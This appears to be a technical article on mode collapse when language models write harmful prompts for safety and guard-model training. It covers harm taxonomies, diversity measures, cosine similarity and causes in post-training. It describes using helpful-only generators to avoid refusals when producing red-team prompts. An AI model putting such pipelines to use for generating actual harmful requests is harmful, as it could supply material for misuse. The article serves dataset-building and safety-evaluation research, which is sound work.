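# Mode collapse within harm categories when language models write safety training prompts

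## How language models are used to write harmful prompts for safety training

An assistant built on a large language model will help with harmful requests as readily as harmless ones unless its developers train it to refuse. That training uses examples of requests the assistant should refuse, often many thousands of them. Developers sort these requests into harm categories, which are broad classes such as fraud, weapons or cybercrime. Language models now write many of the requests. A developer gives a model, called a generator, the list of categories and asks it for requests that fit them.

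A language model given only the word "fraud" tends to write prompts about the same few kinds of fraud in the same few phrasings, a problem called mode collapse. A model trained on those prompts then sees few or no examples of the rest of the category.

### What the requests are for

Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own answers and a second model scores them. Both stages include harmful requests among the prompts.

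For a long time, safety training treated refusal as the right answer to a harmful request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb from 2023 that if refusal pairs make up about 5% of the fine-tuning data, the model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. That 95% holds only for the prompts the testers tried. OpenAI has since moved away from plain refusal. In GPT-5's training, an answer's score is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, while a partial but safe answer can still score above zero. This method needs harmful prompts just as much as refusal training did. Yuan and colleagues assume that every safety prompt has a category, and that every category has a written specification of what an answer may contain.

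Developers also use harmful requests to train guard models, which are classifiers that sit beside the assistant and label prompts, responses or both as safe or harmful. An application can then block the request, log it or pass it on for review, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on one such classifier. Requests near the border between safe and harmful are the hardest to classify. A journalist writing about weapons, or a charity worker helping a victim of fraud, uses much the same words as someone planning a crime, and a guard that has learned to react to vocabulary will label them all harmful. So developers also generate harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones.

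Testing also requires harmful prompts, which must differ from those used in training. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which tunes the safety instruction that a model receives before the user's prompt, uses 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for training, 100 for choosing between versions and 100 for the final test. It counts as failures both harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Yuan and colleagues could test on about 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A group without a product of that size has to write or generate its test prompts.

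### Why a model does the writing

Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, a report on NVIDIA's current guard model, that labelling harmful text requires trained reviewers, costs far more per example than ordinary annotation, and obliges the employer to take some care of the reviewers' welfare. NVIDIA generates synthetic examples of harms that are scarce in existing data, legally restricted, or unsafe for staff to write out.

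Speed is another reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a guard system at Anthropic whose harm categories are rules written in plain English. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) also lists privacy compliance as a reason, presumably because model-written prompts don't come from real users.

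According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, prompts that a model writes freely are cleanly worded and uniform in style. A classifier therefore looks more accurate than it proves to be with real users, who write differently.

Most developers therefore mix their sources. The data behind NVIDIA's model consists, in roughly descending order of volume, of images and text that its own annotators labelled, an existing multilingual set of safety text, harmless documents and charts, dialogues about keeping to a permitted topic, and synthetic examples. The synthetic examples matter despite their small volume because they include the rare policy violations, where little else in the data could compensate for a generator that produces too little variety. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small Russian and English guard whose training data likewise combines moderation datasets, translations and synthetic attacks.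 Other guards rely on a single kind of source. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) takes all 13,000 of its harmful training prompts from a public Anthropic collection, in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful output, and HaloGuard's developers generate their corpus from a written policy.

### The steps from a list of harms to a trained model

The process starts with a list of harm categories, usually with a definition for each. Sharma and colleagues write two lists, one of restricted content and one of permitted content, because a classifier trained without examples of permitted content blocks too much.

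Next the developer sends a request to the generator. An ordinary assistant may refuse to write harmful prompts because of its own safety training, so Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to be helpful without the usual training to be harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) instead divides the job among 74 open models. Each model receives the definition of one risk and writes both risky prompts and harmless counterparts.

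The output then needs filtering. A generator sometimes returns a refusal instead of a prompt, and Sharma and colleagues use a second language model to find and remove the refusals. The SingGuard pipeline also ends with a verification stage. Filters like these judge prompts one at a time, so a thousand versions of the same acceptable prompt would all pass.

People or a model then label the prompts by harm category. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to add a category to each unsafe example in an existing training set, and describes this as weak supervision because nobody checks the labels by hand. In the HiveTraceGuard-Pro corpus, 35,013 unsafe rows each carry one of 14 category labels. The model outputs only yes or no, and the labels are used to balance the data. Category labels can show that there are as many fraud prompts as weapons prompts, but not whether the fraud prompts all concern one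 kind of fraud.

To train an assistant, the developer also needs a response for each prompt. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes a simple method that pairs each harmful query with a refusal drawn at random from 20 fixed templates and includes two benign queries for each harmful one. The method uses several templates so that the model does not fixate on one wording. Training then adjusts the model to produce the paired response when shown the prompt, or the label if it is a guard model.

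### Granite Guardian's request for five

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) includes both the list and the request used for IBM's guard model of the same name, so it is a convenient example, though IBM has since released later versions.

Their list has three levels. The top level covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. These four categories split into 13 subcategories, which split into 53 leaves, the specific topics on which the generator writes. For example, the leaves under private information about individuals include medical information, financial information and biometric data.

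For each leaf, the team filled in a template and sent it to two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. The template opens with "Generate 5 diverse requests that should be refused by a language model" and an instruction to write one request per line. It then gives the name of the subcategory, the leaf and a short description. It ends with instructions to focus on the leaf and make the requests "as specific as possible and realistic to what a user might request".

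Each call to a generator returns a batch of five requests. With 53 leaves and two generators, one pass over the list yields 530 requests, so a developer who wanted 5,000 would need nine or ten passes. Unless someone includes the earlier output in each new call, the generator has no record of what it wrote before, and the word "diverse" can only affect variety within a batch.

The team used the same method to generate harmless look-alikes, five per call, across ten types of innocent question that sound alarming. The template's example is "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" Three models, two of IBM's own and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the prompts, and paid annotators labelled about 2,000 of the prompt-response pairs as safe or unsafe. The team added these to a larger set of human-labelled data, which began with 7,000 pairs whose prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset.

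How much the tree helps depends on how finely it is divided, and IBM's is divided unevenly. Discrimination has seven leaves, including religion, disability and caste. Cyberattacks has only one, also named "Cyberattacks", and the only finer detail is in a description that lists phishing, ransomware and malware, followed by "etc". The subcategory for fraud and illegal activities has six leaves, including illegal trade, terrorist activities and animal abuse, but none is a kind of fraud.

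### A request for the category alone

Without the lower levels of the taxonomy, the request becomes something like "write 50 harmful requests about fraud". Whether the prompts cover invoice fraud, romance scams or fake charities then depends on what the model tends to write. Requesting prompts for each lowest-level category lets the developer choose which kinds of fraud to include, at least down to the level of detail in the taxonomy.

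Some researchers generate prompts for broad harm categories. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini to write requests that should trigger a refusal, 100 per category, and one category combined violence, illegal activities and dangerous content. The researchers supplied examples and mixed the two models' outputs to get more varied phrasing. A hundred prompts is few for such a broad category, but they were meant for studying a model's internal activity, which requires a less comprehensive dataset than training a guard model does.

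*The Safety Operator* asked Claude Opus 4.6 for 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in a single request. The request set a quota for each harm category, from 46 pairs for fraud and deception and 30 for cybercrime down to 6 for self-harm. A few words in brackets followed each category, which for fraud were scams, disinformation and academic fraud. The request also required prompts to be 12 to 14 words long and to open directly. This uniformity was deliberate, because the paper was extending an existing benchmark, JailbreakBench, and the new prompts were meant to resemble the old ones.

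This large batch has one advantage over IBM's five, which is that the generator has the earlier pairs in its context while it writes the later ones. But a quota sets only the number of prompts in each category. A set of 46 fraud prompts would meet its quota whether it described 46 different schemes or one scheme with 46 different victims.

### Putting a number on likeness

A person reading those 46 prompts would soon notice if they all described the same scheme. Nobody can read a few hundred thousand prompts, so developers use embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents a text. The model that produces embeddings is trained to place texts with similar meaning close together.

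The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To compute it, multiply the vectors position by position, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embedding had only three positions. Prompt A asks for help with a fake invoice, prompt B asks for the same thing in other words, and prompt C asks for a fake charity appeal:

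| Prompt | Embedding | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A (fake invoice) | (4, 3, 0) | 5 |
| B (fake invoice, reworded) | (3, 4, 0) | 5 |
| C (fake charity appeal) | (0, 3, 4) | 5 |

For A and B, the products add up to 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, and 24 divided by 25 is 0.96. For A and C, they add up to 0 + 9 + 0 = 9, which gives 0.36. For B and C, the result is 0.48. A developer who treats any pair above 0.9 as near-duplicates would keep A and C and drop B.

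A and C are still related at a score of 0.36, since both are about fraud. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) used pairs with a similarity below 0.2 when it needed unrelated harmful prompts. A cut-off chosen for one embedding model may not suit another, because different models spread the same texts over different ranges of scores.

*REINS* (2026) applies the method to its own test set of 900 harmful prompts, 20 for each scenario. To check whether the prompts had bunched into near-duplicates, the paper embeds them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model, and computes the similarity of all 404,550 pairs.

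## What mode collapse within a harm category means

Cosine similarity compares two prompts at a time, but narrowness is a property of a whole set. For example, a set of fraud prompts is narrow if most of them are about invoice fraud. A definition of mode collapse therefore has to describe how the prompts are distributed across the kinds of request in a category.

### Variety, balance and disparity

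Ecologists and energy planners met this problem earlier, when they wanted to know how diverse a forest is or whether a country depends on too few fuels. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, compared many uses of the word "diversity" and found that they share three properties. All three require sorting items into types, which here means sorting prompts into subtypes.

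Stirling argues that diversity needs variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of types present, balance is how evenly things are spread over those types, and disparity is how different the types are from one another. Variety alone is not enough, because twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. Disparity alone is not enough either, because an electricity system that gets 90% of its supply from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than a system with equal shares of three more similar ones.

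As a hypothetical example, suppose that fraud has 20 subtypes and a developer repeatedly asks a generator for fraud prompts. Five subtypes, including invoice fraud and romance scams, each make up 18% of the output. The other 15, including insurance fraud and payroll fraud, share the remaining 10%, or about 0.67% each.

In 1,000 of these prompts, each common subtype has about 180 and each rare one has six or seven. All 20 subtypes almost certainly appear, so variety looks perfect even though balance is poor. In a sample of 100 prompts, each rare subtype has about an even chance of being absent, and on average only 12 of the 20 appear. How much disparity falls depends on which subtypes dominate. If all five common subtypes involve deceiving a private person by message, the set contains very few prompts about fraud against insurers, employers or tax offices.

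Counting the subtypes present would miss most of this. Yet *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that measure diversity and found that counting was among the most common methods, with almost no pure measures of balance. The survey leaves aside Stirling's single formula for all three properties because later work found flaws in it. It is safer to report the three separately. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) also separates them, testing diversity scores by changing one property while holding the other two fixed.

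### The definition

A generator has collapsed within a harm category when the prompts it writes over many calls concentrate on far fewer subtypes or phrasings than a stated reference mix contains, even though it can write the others when asked.

The definition says "concentrate" because the neglected subtypes rarely vanish. A language model almost never gives a next word a probability of exactly zero, so every subtype remains possible. For this reason *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which studies models that settle on one way of solving a problem during training, defines collapse by the effective number of modes (distinct kinds of solution). In that paper, a fall in the number counts as partial collapse only if it passes a threshold set in advance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats collapse as growing concentration, and adds that a finite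 sample can show only the breadth observed so far. With fraud, a developer might decide in advance that an effective number of subtypes below 10, out of 20, counts as collapse.

The words "over many calls" matter because a single batch can look varied. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, use the term "cross-batch mode collapse" for the loss of variety when a model repeatedly receives the same request without seeing its earlier output. They asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. The first 30 batches were distinct. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.85) of questions in the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure was only 4%. These two harmless subjects differ so much that neither figure helps much in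 predicting the rate for fraud.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study of repetitive stories, defines mode collapse differently, as a model's tendency to overfit on a small set of samples during training. This definition includes a cause. Developers who generate prompts with someone else's model can't see what happened in its training, so they need a definition they can apply using only the output.

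### What the prompts ask and how they ask it

Subtype collapse concerns what the prompts ask for, and phrasing collapse concerns their wording, length and style. They often occur together, but either can occur alone.

A thousand prompts could all concern invoice fraud and still vary widely in wording. One might be a curt command, another a rambling story about a difficult employer, another a question full of spelling mistakes. This is subtype collapse without phrasing collapse. A guard model trained on such a set would get no examples of insurance fraud.

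The reverse case would be 50 prompts for each of the 20 subtypes, all with the same opening words and about the same length. The prompts would cover every subtype of fraud, but a guard might learn to react to the opening and then miss a real user's request for insurance fraud that is worded differently. Uniform wording can also be deliberate, as in *The Safety Operator*.

An experiment in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) also separated variety of wording from variety of content. Paid workers read a short context and wrote a set of responses to it. The researchers had some workers keep the content narrow and others vary it, and encouraged everyone to use different words and phrases in each response. The resulting sets had similar variety of wording but different variety of content, so the researchers could check whether automatic scores detected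 the difference in content. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which reviews this line of work, existing scores measure variety of wording well and variety of meaning poorly. A set of prompts may therefore score well despite subtype collapse.

Lingo and Chhajer give "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel" as an example of one idea in two wordings. They argue that a classifier trained on 1,000 paraphrases of 50 concepts learns about 50 things, however large the dataset looks.

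A developer can also control subtype and phrasing separately. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses a generation template with separate slots for the category, specific crime, style and language. The developer fixes the crime, but the generator may ignore the style where it doesn't suit that crime, so the template controls subtypes more firmly than phrasing.

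### Problems that resemble mode collapse

Imbalance between categories is the easiest to rule out because you can detect it from category labels alone. A dataset with 900 fraud prompts and 100 weapons prompts is unbalanced even if each group covers its subtypes evenly.

Mode collapse is easily confused with model collapse, which usually refers to what happens when developers train a model on the output of an earlier model, then train another on the output of that one, and so on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Under one of them, the later models lose or blur together some of the modes in the real data, and researchers sometimes call this "mode collapse" too. By contrast, a single generator whose weights never change can produce the problem with fraud prompts in an afternoon. The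 two problems can be connected, though, since *Is Convergence Inevitable?* cites evidence that a model trained on a narrow teacher's output inherits the narrowness and may amplify it.

A generator may also refuse to write some subtypes, and once a filter removes the refusals, the remaining prompts can look just like the output of a collapsed generator. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that safety training makes harmful output scarce, leaving developers short of the examples they need to train safety classifiers. Their study concerns harmful responses, so it is only indirect evidence about models that write prompts. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* treats the share of attempts that succeed separately from the spread of the successful ones. A developer can similarly separate refusal from collapse by counting refusals before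 filtering them out.

A more direct check is to ask the generator for a missing subtype by name, such as payroll fraud. If it writes good prompts, it was already able to, and their earlier absence was mode collapse. If it refuses or returns something harmless, the developer needs a different generator, such as the helpful-only model that Sharma and colleagues used.

Finally, a category may really be narrow. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* points out that variety can never exceed the number of types in the classification. An effective number of six is poor coverage if 20 subtypes exist but nearly complete if only seven do. Judging coverage therefore requires a reliable list of subtypes. A list written by the generator may have the same gaps as its prompts, so fraud investigators would be a better source.

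### Choosing the reference

Calling the fraud output collapsed assumes some other mix that it ought to have resembled. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, make this comparison exact. They start from the probability that two outputs drawn at random are the same, which they call a collision. Applied to subtypes, with $p_i$ as the share of subtype $i$, it is

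$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

In the fraud example, the five common subtypes contribute 5 × 0.18², or 0.162, and the 15 rare ones add less than 0.001. The total is about 0.163, so two random prompts concern the same subtype roughly one time in six. The effective number of subtypes is 1/0.163, or about 6.1, which means the output is as concentrated as if it had about six equally common subtypes.

Skobelev and colleagues then divide the model's collision probability by that of the reference. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 means the model's output is more varied than the reference, which they call over-dispersion. When they gave opinion surveys to four small open models, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 against the answers of real respondents. On programming problems, two of the four wrote more varied solutions than human programmers had. A developer therefore can't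 assume that a generator has collapsed, and has to choose a reference to compare it with.

Developers may aim for equal coverage of subtypes because a guard model needs examples of even a rare subtype to learn it, and because most developers have no record of what people would really ask. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, covers categories equally, with 10 prompts for each of the 14 used by Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. But equal shares depend on how someone drew up the list. If a developer splits invoice fraud, one of 20 subtypes, into five finer ones, the list grows to 24 and invoice fraud's share rises from 5% to 21%, although nothing about fraud has changed. Stirling warns that any measure based on counting types can be arbitrary in this way.

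A guard's mistakes do most harm on the kinds of requests people actually make, which is a reason to use the pattern of real misuse as the reference. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* draws its other 60 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to preserve the natural pattern of harmful queries. But it draws them from a pool of 19,829 prompts that both OpenAI's moderation labels and Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. Any subtype that either classifier tends to overlook is therefore under-represented in the reference, and those are the subtypes for which a new guard most needs examples. Logs also can't include kinds of fraud that nobody has tried yet.

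Some subtypes do far more damage than others, so a developer might give the more severe ones more of the training data. Stirling's framework allows for this by adding the value of a mix's individual parts to the value of its diversity, and it accepts that getting more of one may mean giving up some of the other. However, people will disagree about severity ratings. Severity also measures the damage if the model fails, not the chance that it will, so a model that already reliably refuses the gravest requests may learn little from another thousand of them.

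The choice changes the verdict on the same fraud output. All the references in this table are invented:

| Reference mix | Collision probability of the reference | Generator's ratio | Prompts that would have to change subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage, 5% for each subtype | 0.050 | 3.25 | 65% |
| Real misuse, if one of the five common subtypes made up 90% and the others shared 10% equally | 0.811 | 0.20 | 72% |
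| Severity, if two of the rare subtypes counted ten times as much as each of the others | 0.151 | 1.08 | 77% |

The generator in the last row nearly ignored the two subtypes that matter most, yet its ratio of 1.08 makes it look almost perfectly calibrated. The ratio compares only how concentrated the two mixes are, not which subtypes they are concentrated in. The last column accounts for the subtypes by adding up how far each over-supplied one exceeds its share in the reference, which gives the proportion of prompts that a developer would have to replace.

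Equal coverage is probably the best starting point for a developer with no traffic of its own. Its main weakness is that it depends on the list of subtypes, but anyone can read that list and object to it, while gaps in a filtered log are hard to see. The developer can then keep a minimum number of prompts for every subtype and use severity ratings to decide which subtypes get more.

### Different products, same request

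A set of 500 prompts might ask for help with selling counterfeit goods and differ only in the product they name. The set would have low disparity, because selling a counterfeit handbag and selling a counterfeit belt are hardly different kinds of request, even though counting each product as a subtype would give 500 subtypes in perfect balance. The prompts also share one sentence, so the set suffers from phrasing collapse too.

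The product can matter, though. Counterfeit heart medicine can kill the buyer, and a developer's policy may well put it in another category. A practical test is to train a guard on prompts about some of the products and test it on the rest. If a guard trained only on handbags catches the belts but misses the medicine, then handbags and belts belong to one subtype and medicine to another. By this test, the 500 prompts might contain three or four subtypes.

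The opposite case is a set of prompts with nearly identical wording and different harms. "Help me write a fake invoice", "help me write a fake prescription" and "help me write a fake reference" differ by only one word. The harms range from theft to drug misuse to putting an unqualified person in charge of children, and a developer might assign them to three different categories. By the definition, this set has collapsed in phrasing but not in subtype. The remedy is to reword the prompts and keep all three, whereas a filter that deletes similar-looking prompts could remove two of them.

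## Why a generator keeps returning the same subtypes

A collapsed generator can write about payroll fraud when asked, but almost never does so when the request says only "fraud". Some explanations concern the model's training, and others concern how developers call it. The experiments below measured metaphors, stories, survey answers, poems and coin flips rather than harmful prompts, so applying their results to fraud is an inference. The exception is the arithmetic of repeated calls, which holds for any subject.

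### Skew in the base model

The text used to train a base model (the model before post-training) presumably discusses romance scams far more often than payroll fraud, so some skew is likely from the start.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* argues that this early skew is the main cause. The researchers had three base models complete metaphors on five topics, 100 times each. When the request only began a metaphor about time, Llama 3.1 8B gave varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, 87% of Llama's completions compared time to a river. With that cue, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of completions, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

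The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics. It still developed a clear favourite for four of them. Next they tried to create new favourites by adding one food metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich. The tuned model didn't pick up the sandwich metaphor and wrote about a river 48% of the time. Adding a comparison that the model already favoured worked much better, raising its share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. They concluded that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a preference but can't introduce one.

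That conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to make the model use it. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples, and the researchers did not test changes on that scale. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text does not by itself predict which one the model favours. A developer therefore can't predict which kinds of fraud will dominate just by counting how often the web mentions each one.

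### How preference training could sharpen the skew

In preference training, a model learns to produce the kind of answer that raters chose over an alternative. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared five pairs of open models. The models in each pair shared a base model, but only one had gone through preference training. The models named a colour for each of 199 words and judged, for example, whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers varied the models' settings or gave them invented personas to imitate a population. No model matched the spread of human answers, and the preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their partners. These models are now old and small, but newer work has continued to study the same question.

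One proposed reason, from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is that raters give typical answers a little extra credit because people tend to prefer familiar text. The paper tests this on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, with the answers in each pair matched for correctness. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

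They then worked out what this does to a model trained on such ratings. If several answers are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability for an answer, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

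To apply this to the 20 kinds of fraud, treat each subtype as a single possible answer, and suppose that the base model gives five subtypes 10% each and the other 15 about 3.3% each:

| γ | Each of the 5 common subtypes | Each of the 15 rare subtypes | Effective number of subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 10% | 3.33% | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | 1.67% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.67% | 6.1 |

The bottom row is the fraud output from the running example. A base model that favoured the common subtypes by three to one would produce it at γ = 3, which raises the advantage to 27 to one. This value of γ is invented, because β varies between developers and the measured α applies to average probability per word, not to a whole answer.

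Familiar text is often clear, and correctness is only one part of quality, so raters may be partly rewarding clarity when they score familiar text higher. The ratings are also of answers to users, whereas a generator of fraud prompts writes the users' messages, so the bias would have to carry over from one kind of text to the other. And if some narrowing happens before preference training, typicality bias can't explain that part.

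### The dispute over when the narrowing happens

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes repetitive answers to preference training. Liu asked models factual questions ten times each and counted the questions on which all ten answers fell into one group. Across the training stages of a Mistral 7B model, the share was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference training. Qwen3-14B went from 1.0% to 28.5% between its base and finished versions, but that comparison does not show how much each training stage contributed. The finished version of Tulu 3, which also went through preference training, scored only 0.5%. The measure counts only complete agreement, so it would miss a fall from eight different answers to two.

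*Is Convergence Inevitable?* found a very different pattern in Tulu 3. It sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the answers to most questions already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and later training stages raised it only modestly. The questions with the most uniform answers were largely the same from one stage to the next. This is good evidence that the narrowing happens before preference training. But the comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused the narrowing or only revealed what was already there.

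Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They followed OLMo 3 at its 7-billion-parameter size along three training routes, using 15 general tasks such as summarising, programming and story writing. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored:

| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
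|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained on reasoning examples from two teacher models | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained on examples from more varied sources | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct are trained with the same sequence of methods but lose variety at different points, a difference Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the training data. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and restored some of the variety that model had lost. Some of the base model's variety also comes from mistakes. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test. In story writing, the finished Think and Instruct models beat the base model in over 97% of comparisons, even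 though their stories were far more alike.

The finished models used vocabulary at least as varied as the base model's, but they lost variety in meaning and repeated much the same content. A set of fraud prompts would show the same pattern if it covered only a few subtypes of fraud in varied wording.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also point to fine-tuning data as a cause. They asked for stories from base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes, and a judge model labelled each story's location, genre and six other attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further. They argue that fine-tuning data covers a narrow range of topics, and that models learn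 this narrowness along with the good answers. Larger models fit the data more closely, so they lose more variety.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on survey answers and found that, after roughly 3,000 examples, the concentration of every model's answers was within 10% of the human level. With very little data, one model that had started near the human level first became more than twice as concentrated as the human answers.

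They explain collapse and over-dispersion as errors from fitting too few examples. Let $p_i$ be the reference share of subtype $i$, $b_i$ the model's average error on that share over repeated training runs, $V$ the variance of the model's shares between runs, and $C$ the reference's collision probability. The expected ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C}\left(V + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i\right)$$

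The first two terms in the brackets can't be negative, so they can only increase collapse. Suppose the reference splits evenly between invoice fraud and payroll fraud, and training gives 60/40 in one run and 40/60 in the next. The average of the two runs matches the reference, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the reference.

The third term can be negative, which causes over-dispersion, meaning the model's output is too even. For example, if the reference is 90/10 and an undertrained model still produces 50/50, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.82, or about 0.61.

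The two results on fine-tuning data are compatible, because in both experiments more data moved the model towards the mix the data contained. The survey experiment used examples from the population the researchers wanted to match, while the story experiment used general instruction data. The sandwich metaphor fits this pattern too, since one copy did not overcome the base model's preference but several copies did.

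Most plausibly, a generator learns to favour certain subtypes in pretraining, the fine-tuning data determines how heavily it relies on them, and the effect of preference training varies by recipe. Ordinary fine-tuning data probably contains few examples of varied sets of fraud prompts. If so, little in post-training would correct the generator's existing preferences.

### What a model can list and what it samples

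A model usually knows more subtypes than the few it keeps returning. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested models by requesting every answer to simple questions with many possible answers. Within 100 answers, a small Llama model and GPT-4o each covered about 92% of the possibilities. A model writing a list can see its earlier items, which should make it less likely to repeat its favourite.

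Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference with American states. Direct requests for a state kept returning California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states together with probabilities, the probabilities it gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tested the gap between knowing a distribution and sampling from it, using distributions described in the request. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could correctly name the type and parameters of most of them. But when asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models without extra training did no better overall, and the best fix that required no training removed only 19% of the error. These results show only that a model can have the right information and still sample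 badly, because repeating a distribution from the request is easier than knowing the kinds of fraud.

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) examined the gap in about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses. The figure was about 12% in a set of published human poems, but the comparison is rough because that set contained only 1,442 poems. Rare words and rhymes still appeared throughout the models' output, much as payroll fraud does in the running example.

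### Fixed templates and examples

When developers reuse a template, any examples in it influence every batch. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, base models wrote more similar metaphors after seeing three famous ones. Examples about nature led to more comparisons to things such as mist, seeds and fog, while unusual examples made the metaphors slightly more varied.

IBM's template for cyberattacks describes the category as phishing, ransomware, malware, "etc", which probably steers its generators in the same way. Such a list may improve coverage of the three named subtypes while drawing prompts away from those covered only by "etc".

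But varying the request doesn't remove the favourites. Matthews and Hamilton had models write 70,680 different requests for poems, partly so that no single wording could bias the results. Every model still used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The requests may have been less varied than one would expect from so many, because models wrote them all from one set of instructions, but a fixed template can't be the whole explanation.

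### Calls with no memory

A generator keeps no record of earlier calls, so after writing 90 prompts about the five common subtypes, it is just as likely to write the next one about them. This lack of memory leaves the skew uncorrected but doesn't cause it.

The effect is easy to calculate. If a subtype has probability $p_i$, one prompt misses it with probability $1 - p_i$, and $n$ independent prompts all miss it with probability $(1 - p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all subtypes gives the expected number that never appear:

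$$U(n) = \sum_i (1 - p_i)^n$$

In the fraud example, the five common subtypes contribute almost nothing to the sum after 100 prompts. Each of the 15 rare ones has a probability of about 0.0067, so $U(100)$ is 15 × 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or about 7.7. A generator that spread its prompts evenly across the 20 subtypes would miss an average of about 0.1 subtypes after 100 prompts, and about 7.7 after 19 prompts.

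| Prompts | Expected subtypes missing | Average per common subtype | Average per rare subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 18 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 90 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 180 | 6.7 |
| 7,500 | almost none | 1,350 | 50 |

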